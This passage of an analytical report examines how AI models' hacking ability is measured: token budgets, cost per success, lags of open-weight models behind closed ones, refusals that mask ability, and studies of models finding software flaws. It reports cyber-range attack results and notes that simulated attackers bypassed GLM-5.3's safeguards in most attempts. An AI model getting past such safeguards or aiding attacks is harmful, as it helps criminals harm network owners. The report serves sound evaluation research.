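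The study can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. A model can use 50 million tokens only if the scaffold preserves the right information, and newer models may be better at working from condensed notes. AISI compared models in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model. The study included enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to measure success rates precisely.

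*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had made five attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the token budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two more successes in that last doubling are enough to meet the threshold.

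The comparison between models is more informative. The rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain from extra tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. Newer models also solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently, and generally used fewer tokens on the tasks they could do. A small token budget therefore hides some of the progress between generations, especially on the hardest tasks.

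Scores depend on the token limit partly because longer tasks need more tokens. In July 2026, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time a human would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needs millions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that would separate the best models from the rest.

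The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's usual limit for these estimates, the best models could do tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could do tasks of about 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons seemed to double every five months at the smaller budget, they would seem to double about every three months at the larger one.

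More compute doesn't help on every kind of test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. In the CTF experiments, models also learned immediately whether they had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a larger budget raised scores by 8 points without such feedback and by 15 with it. Larger budgets may therefore help less in real attacks where the attacker can't easily tell what worked.

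### Budgets on long simulated attacks

Larger token budgets also help on cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Performance again rose by similar amounts with each doubling of tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra technical skill from the person running the model.

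On the 32-step corporate network, "The Last Ones", the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. If ten times the tokens raised the 9.8 average by 59%, it would reach about 15.6. That gain of about six steps compares with a gap of about eight between the two models. The best single run reached 22 steps. The second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, was much harder, and even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

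"No plateau" in this paper means that giving a model more tokens kept helping. Separately, the paper reports that each generation of models beat the previous one at the same budget.

McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models had stopped improving on the corporate network by 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. These two are easier to compare because, beyond that point, the gap between them no longer depends on the exact token limit.

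### An invented example

Suppose an older and a newer model both score 20% with 1 million tokens per attempt. The older one gains 4 percentage points each time the budget doubles, and the newer one gains 7. These numbers are made up, but AISI found the same pattern.

| Tokens per attempt | Older model | Newer model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 8 million | 32% | 41% | 9 points |
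| 64 million | 44% | 62% | 18 points |

An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens will see a false plateau. At 64 million tokens, the models' scores are 18 points apart.

Suppose the evaluator tests the newer model with 64 million tokens but reuses an old score for the older model, from a test with 1 million. The gap appears to be 42 points, more than twice the gap with equal budgets. If the two models had been equally good, this mistake could have hidden a plateau. The same thing can happen when an evaluator puts less effort into testing an open-weight model than a frontier one.

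To reach the same 62% as the newer model, the older model would need about 1.4 billion tokens per attempt, 23 times as many, assuming its score kept rising at the same rate. If its tokens cost a twentieth as much, an attacker would pay only about 15% more per attempt to use it. The large gap between the models' scores at equal token budgets would then nearly disappear at equal cost.

A very large budget on an easy test can also produce a false plateau, because the gap between the older and newer models shrinks again as the newer model's score nears 100%.

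*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then worked out how the same runs would have scored with a limit of $0.80.

| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |

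The larger budget halved GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, from about 15 points to 8. But GPT-5.5 had no room left to improve, because it failed only seven of its 117 attempts and refused the task in all seven. The narrower gap is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek V4 Flash was catching up.

### The cost of a success

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a way to judge whether an attack would be affordable. It is the cost of all attempts, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $5 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $25.

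With a very small token budget, almost every attempt fails, so the average number of tokens used per success is high. That number falls as the budget grows, but eventually it rises again because the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult tasks.

The budget with the lowest cost per success is usually much smaller than the budget with the highest success rate. If every attempt uses its full budget, doubling the budget doubles the cost, so the cost per success falls only if the success rate more than doubles. In the invented example, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens raises the newer model's success rate from 20% to 27%, but each success costs about 48% more. The actual increase would be smaller because successful attempts end before using their full budget.

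Kassianik and colleagues' results show that a model with cheap tokens, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, isn't necessarily cheap to use. Dividing the total cost by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.48 per success for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.39 for GPT-5.5. (Their own figures are three times as high, because they divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of tasks solved per round.) DeepSeek V4 Flash needed far more tool calls, averaging 145 per attempt against 21 for GPT-5.5.

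With the $0.80 limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost per success falls to about $0.34, slightly less than GPT-5.5's at the $2.10 limit. Raising the limit added 12 successes and about $18, or roughly $1.54 for each extra success. The average at the higher limit is only $0.48 because most of the successes were on tasks that the model could already solve cheaply.

Cost per success also depends on which tasks are in the test. A model can have a low average cost because it solves many easy tasks, yet still fail against a particular well-defended target however much is spent. The figure leaves out the attacker's other expenses, such as computers and staff, and the risk of being caught.

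### Choosing a budget

The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A government that wants to know what a hostile state could do with a model needs to measure the highest ability the model can reach, so the test should continue until extra tokens stop helping. Someone studying opportunistic crime needs to know what a model can do cheaply, because criminals can move on to an easier target when an attack gets expensive.

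Current limits often reflect what evaluators can afford more than what attackers can. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's hardest tasks sometimes cost nearly $100 per run. Many attackers could afford that for a valuable target, but evaluators have to pay for hundreds of runs. At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

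Much lower spending limits are still common. For example, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tests six of the strongest available models on 240 tasks and counts an attempt as a failure once it has cost $3. This is a reasonable way to compare what models can do for $3, but it can't show what they could do with more. The results will also go out of date as tokens get cheaper, even if the models stay the same.

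McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success across a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. Readers can then see what a model can do for a few dollars and whether it was still improving at the largest budget tested. Many published results leave out the information needed for even a basic comparison. Of 61 sources the researchers checked, covering benchmarks in several fields, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

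## Are leading and trailing models tested on equal terms?

In July 2026, AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models that gave each the same tasks, token limit and number of attempts. It matched each open-weight model with closed models that had similar results, then counted the months between their release dates. By this measure, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

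On the 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. The match held at all four difficulty levels, so easy tasks that every model could do don't fully explain it, although the hardest level has only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) read the same chart as placing DeepSeek's model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. On that reading, the lag could be up to eight months.

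The lag was longer on cyber ranges. In the simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking. DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier on this range was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline figure. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few.

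All these lags are rough because a model can only be matched with closed models that exist. For GLM-5.2, the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag is the time between the releases of two consecutive versions of Claude Opus. A slightly better result on the range could have cut its measured lag there by more than two months.

A short lag in time can also mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever recorded. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its combined cyber scale, but far behind the leaders. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview, and 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April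 jumps.

Trailing models seem to have repeated at least part of the leading models' gains. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and had predicted that this ability would spread. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That lag is close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. If hacking ability had levelled off below the frontier, the best open-weight model should have caught up with the closed ones instead of staying half a year behind.

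### How far behind was Kimi K3?

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot AI released its weights. The table shows Kimi K3's results on the two tests they reported, next to GLM-5.2's and the average for the leading US models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
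| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 may still have had some chance of a full exploit despite the zero in the second row, because a model with a 7% chance on each flaw would score zero on 41 flaws about one time in twenty. On the range, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it initial access.

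Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading models are anonymous. They probably weren't just Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which averaged 49% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report earlier that month. Newer models or a change in the set-up would explain the leading models' higher figure in the later report. GLM-5.2's score also rose between the two reports, from 21% to 24%, so the set-up may have changed a little. Without the leading models' names, nobody can convert the gap in scores into a lag in months. Still, Kimi K3 scored 32%, below GPT-5.5's 41%, so on this test it had not caught up with a model from April.

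CAISI based its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, because the model's hosting set-up limited which tests CAISI could run. The rating's wide margin of error accounts for chance on 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is worse at exploits than at other kinds of hacking.

That possibility is realistic, judging by an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested it on two benchmarks in late 2025, and a rating from either one alone would have been misleading. The model scored 15 points behind GPT-5 on CVE-Bench (50.5% to 65.6%) but more than 33 points behind on Cybench (40.0% to 73.5%). It beat gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 8 points on CVE-Bench but lost to it by almost 10 on Cybench.

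Results from a third evaluator suggest that Kimi K3 really was behind, and not only on exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a copy that Irregular hosted itself. The model did well on short exercises and was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios. Closed models had first done this in early 2026, so by that standard the lag was about half a year. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which uses real products. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over a long operation.

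The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason Kimi K3 might be weaker at exploits than at coding. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very few exploits. This explanation is a guess that depends on the accusation being true. If it is right, the low score reflects a real weakness in the model that better testing wouldn't remove.

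### Do fixed test settings underrate open-weight models?

Some users of open-weight models think these evaluations underestimate the models' abilities. Kimi K3 tends to use a lot of tokens, so a fixed token limit may stop it early, and other models need particular settings or handle very long inputs badly. AISI partly agrees, saying that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. It made no special effort to find the tools and settings that suit them best.

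On short tasks, the token limit doesn't seem to explain the lag. AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks in its suite with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. Both groups must therefore have benefited about equally from the extra tokens. The check covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not Kimi K3 or the ranges.

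We can only roughly estimate how much the token limit affected Kimi K3's result on "The Last Ones". In AISI's earlier range study, ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%. If Kimi K3 improved by the full 59% when given a billion tokens instead of 100 million, it would reach about step 27 on average. The leaders reached step 28.5 with 100 million. The token limit could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but only on generous assumptions, and the leaders would probably improve with a billion tokens too.

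Test settings can also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using instructions supplied by its developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without them. Nobody has published the same check for hacking tasks. But a loss of that size would hardly change the comparison with GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 would have had to nearly double its score to match it.

CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It chose this version because Z.ai appears to use it too, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression hadn't lowered performance much. Such problems mostly affect open-weight models, because evaluators usually reach closed ones through services that the developers or their partners have set up.

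Equal token limits favour closed models in one respect, because their tokens cost more. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on short tasks that both always solved.

### When a refusal looks like inability

Developers of closed models train them to refuse harmful requests and add system-level safeguards, such as programs that detect and block suspicious activity. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, but it left every model's refusal training in place. Refusals could therefore have made the scores of all the models, open and closed, slightly too low.

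Someone who tests the public versions may get very different results. Suppose a model could solve a share p of the tasks but refuses a share r of them, regardless of difficulty. Its score is

p(1 − r)

A frontier model that could solve 80% of tasks but refuses 40% of them scores 48%. A trailing model that could solve 50% and never refuses scores 50%. The two look about equally able, so refusals alone create a false plateau.

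Refusals can also hide progress between two generations of one company's models, because newer models may have stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those requests aren't benchmark tasks, and nobody has reported how often the public versions refuse ExploitBench tasks. If they refused them at the same rates, GPT-6 Astra's score would fall from 100% to about 9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to about 32%, so the better model would look much worse. OpenAI got the 100% score using the access it gives approved defenders, not the version that ordinary customers use. AISI gives a similar warning about its Zero Energy results, which came from models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

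Anthropic has sold one model under two names. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic explained that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable can spot flaws in code but can't exploit them. An evaluator with access only to Fable might conclude that Anthropic's best model was poor at exploiting flaws.

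Open-weight models usually refuse less, but how often they refuse depends on how the test is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, yet it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a criminal purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's short tasks, mostly ones about working out how a program functions without its source code, but AISI says safeguards hardly affected the results.

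Whether to leave safeguards on depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They should be off when testing whether hacking ability levels off, because a refusal doesn't measure skill. An evaluator who wants to know how much a new open-weight model would help criminals should compare it with what they can already get, and leave closed models' safeguards on because a model that refuses criminals is not much use to them. Fasano and colleagues found that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the method, while the same methods never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. On these figures, GLM-5.3 could add a lot to what criminals can do even if its ability is well behind the frontier.

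### Removing the skill itself

A model that refuses hacking tasks still has the skill, so its score recovers when the evaluator switches the safeguards off. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks that the model learns from by trial and error, but kept general coding material. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

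Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own exploit test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

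The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and moved it from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. But they undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with normal defences on, and requires the model to run code of its choosing. These tasks aren't trivial, so a success rate of 81% is high for a model that anyone can download.

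The improvement may also help explain why Kimi K3 did badly in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. If its exploit score could rise from 33% to 81% in three months with most of the security material removed, the underlying model wasn't holding Kimi K3 back. More practice on general coding tasks may have been enough. However, Moonshot ran this test itself, and AISI and CAISI used a different one.

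Deliberate cuts to a model's abilities complicate any comparison based on released models. Moonshot says that releasing K3.1 Pro is acceptable partly because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If other developers adopt the same policy, the lag between open and closed models will partly reflect how much they chose to hold back. An evaluator who didn't know about the cuts could mistake 81% for the highest score Moonshot was able to reach.

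### Scores that share a benchmark's name

Most people compare models using published scores, but two scores for the same benchmark may come from different tests. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 34 of them, without showing the model the source code or a description of the flaw. CAISI's version has 15 tasks. On ExploitBench, CAISI reported the share of capabilities a model achieved, while OpenAI gave full marks for one success in five attempts.

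Developers' tables often mix results from different sources. Maier found that Moonshot took its rivals' scores in K3.1 Pro's general benchmarks from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort. Small differences between models in a table like that mean very little, even if each score is accurate.

The number of attempts can distort a comparison more than any of this. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, it fails one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

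pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to a trailing model with a 30% chance on every task and a frontier model with a 60% chance.

| Attempts allowed | Trailing model | Frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 84% | 33 points |
| 5 | 83.2% | 99.0% | 16 points |
| 12 | 98.6% | almost 100% | 1.4 points |

When two models each get 12 attempts at a task, one that is half as likely to succeed on a single attempt can look about as good as the other. The comparison is even more misleading if only the trailing model gets 12 attempts. Suppose the frontier model succeeds on 60% of single attempts, and the trailing model succeeds on 30% but has a 98.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (its pass@12). If a developer reported that 98.6% beside the frontier model's 60%, the trailing model would appear to be far ahead.

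Allowing more attempts affects scores much as easier tasks would, and it can widen the gap between models as well as shrink it. On a very hard test where one model has a 1% chance of success per attempt and another has 5%, the pass@12 scores are about 11% and 46%, so a gap of 4 percentage points becomes one of 35.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. At the other extreme, a model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 30% however many attempts it gets. Real models fall in between, so a given single-attempt average usually produces a lower pass@k than the formula predicts. Nobody can convert a published pass@12 score exactly to pass@1 without the results for each task.

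Running the formula backwards still gives a lower limit on a model's average single-attempt success rate. Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If attempts are independent, the average single-attempt rate was at least 54% for the model without the cuts, 42% for the released model and 13% for Kimi K3. If those were the actual averages, the cuts removed more than a quarter of the improvement over Kimi K3, compared with a sixth on the published scores. Allowing three attempts per task may therefore have made the cuts look less effective than they were.

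Even the label pass@12 is somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI says of its CTF results that it made 16 attempts per task and calculated pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). Suppose a model succeeds in one of 16 attempts. Twelve attempts chosen at random have a 75% chance of including the success, so the task should count as 0.75. If OpenAI picked the best 12, they would always include the success, and the task would count as 1.

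For some attackers, a score based on many attempts is the realistic one. At the prices AISI used, someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on "The Last Ones" about 71 times for the cost of one run with Opus 4.6. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 1% chance of completing the range on each run, it would have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs. AISI hasn't reported DeepSeek V4 Pro completing the range, and ten runs are too few to tell a 1% chance from no chance.

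## Can small or older models find the same software flaws as frontier ones?

The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the frontier on the tests described so far, most of which involve attacking something. Finding flaws in source code, where the public case for a plateau is strongest, may be different. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it highlighted long-standing flaws the model had found in widely used software. Within days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, reported that small open-weight models could recognise some of them too.

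### What AISLE tested

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, describes how the company tested eight models on two of the showcased flaws, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. AISLE cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained each flaw and showed it to the models without giving them tools. The FreeBSD instructions explained which data came from the network. The OpenBSD instructions, quoted in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, told the models to consider the type of arithmetic problem behind the flaw.

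All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one model fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, while another did so partly and six missed it.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed the code. Fort ran six of the models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions.

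| Model | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Wrongly flagged the repaired code | Worked out the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Partly |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No |

The six small models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that answered "flawed" every time would have passed the original FreeBSD test. The models did better than that, because they identified the actual mistake and calculated how much room the code had left, but three of them never detected the fix.

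Fort also gave more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified it as safe, while several larger models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. He calls the frontier "jagged", meaning that no model is best at every security task. This part of the evidence is thin because it rests on one textbook exercise that was almost certainly in the training data. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

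Fort argues that a well-built system can narrow the search to a few suspicious passages of code, after which a cheap model is good enough. He doesn't claim that a small model would have found these flaws unaided. If he is right, most of the advantage in finding flaws comes from the system, and restricting access to the best model protects less than it seems to.

### Why the task matters

Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because nearly all the code in a real project is sound. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed passages and 10% of sound ones, and it searches 10,000 passages, of which 10 contain flaws. It finds 9 of the flaws and raises 999 false alarms (10% of the 9,990 sound passages), so someone has to check about 112 reports for each real flaw found.

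A second model that also flags 90% of flawed passages, but only 1% of sound ones, would raise about 100 false alarms, so one in every 12 of its reports would be a real flaw. On a test of only flawed passages, both models would score 90%, and an evaluator would see a false plateau.

Frontier models also raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), whose authors promote their own security model, measured false-alarm rates of 15% to 46% for frontier models judging single functions. Even at 15%, the invented search would produce about 1,500 false alarms. AISI had the same problem when it used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, having a model read the source code was the easiest to set up but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had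 to sort through the reports.

Building a working exploit is a separate task. AISLE asked the models it tested how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible answers, but it didn't have them build or run an exploit. Fort accepts that this step may depend more on frontier models.

### Taking away the hints

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, repeated the test without AISLE's hints. It ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each. When given the whole file and simply asked to find the vulnerability, no model fully identified the OpenBSD flaw in any run. On FreeBSD, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding, in two of eight runs.

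The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all named the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven of eight runs. On the OpenBSD function, Qwen roughly matched Opus 4.6, while Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs. These results support AISLE's critics, who argue that selecting the right code is a large part of finding a flaw, but they also support AISLE, because the more famous model isn't always better once that code has been selected.

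Semgrep had no access to Mythos Preview, so its test can't show whether that model would have found the flaws under the same conditions. Anthropic's own search also used far more than one request per file. Anthropic ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws, ran many copies of the model and checked the results.

In a more controlled comparison, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, tools for reading the code and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2, possibly in a different version, had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run when AISLE showed it the function, but it missed that flaw all three times when it had whole files to read.

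This looks like a real gap between stronger and weaker models, but the measurement is rough. GPT-5.5's five successes came from only two of the flaws. David and Gervais label the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, which is about a year older. Kimi K2's runs cost $3.50 in total, against about $61 for GPT-5.5, so Kimi K2 could have had about 17 times as many attempts for the same money. David and Gervais didn't test whether that would have closed the gap.

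### Can the system do the selecting and checking?

AISLE responded to the complaint about hints by building a scanner that works without them. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times. During the review, it can search the rest of the code.

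Repeated checking can remove most false alarms if the mistakes in each round are independent. If the model in the invented example rechecked its 1,008 reports with the same error rates, it would keep about 8 real flaws and 100 false alarms. A third check would leave about 7 and 10. But models often repeat their mistakes, so later checks have to bring in new information. Three of AISLE's models wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD code in every run, so asking them again would not have removed the false alarm.

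AISLE's scanner seems to do that. Across six models with three runs each, it found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs when given the whole file, and it wrongly reported the flaw in the repaired version in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed on the repaired function every time, now passed every time. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight when Semgrep gave it the whole file and a plain request. However, AISLE checked only whether the scanner still reported this flaw in the repaired file, and didn't count any other false alarms there.

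Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, with help from coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error that had been there for about 26 years. All the experiments cost less than $100 in model fees. The results are good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws in important software, but they don't show what share of the kernel's flaws the scanner found or how many of the unreviewed reports were wrong. Fort acknowledges that this simple scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier.

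In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Of the 30 reports that survived with the first model, Gemma 4 31B, only one described a real defect, and it wasn't the showcased flaw. The second model's surviving reports didn't include the flaw either. But Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the vulnerable file, so its first miss was bad luck, and a single run is a poor guide to what these models can do.

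Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the model had to check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's reports from 30 to 5 without changing the model. When he fed in a report of the showcased flaw, the new stage kept it every time. These results support AISLE's view, though he already knew the right answer when he designed the stage.

A better test of AISLE's argument would run the same system on one unmodified codebase with a range of models, including a frontier one, each with the same budget. It would use unpublished flaws and count every false alarm and the hours people spent checking the findings. If the argument is right, the frontier model should find few real flaws that the cheaper models miss, and its findings should take about as long to check. None of the published studies does all of this.

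AISLE's own benchmark meets some of the conditions. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models by giving them the files that contained 95 published flaws from eight projects. With four passes over each file, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 flaws, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. Together, the ten models found 85. One pass from each of four different models found slightly more, on average, than four passes from the best one.

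These are strong results for cheap models, but they don't amount to a plateau. AISLE's system had found all 95 flaws in the first place, so the benchmark leaves out anything that only a better system or model would catch. Simecek and colleagues also tested no frontier model as a detector. Among the models they did test, the newer or larger version in a family found more each time:

| Weaker version | Flaws found | Stronger version | Flaws found |
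|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | GPT-OSS 120B | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 46 | GPT-5.4 mini | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 |

The table gives the results with the scanner's briefing stage switched on. Difficulty also varied a lot by programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language most operating systems are written in. Small models may therefore be nearly good enough for ordinary web applications but still fall well short on the kind of code Anthropic showcased.

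### A comparison that includes frontier models

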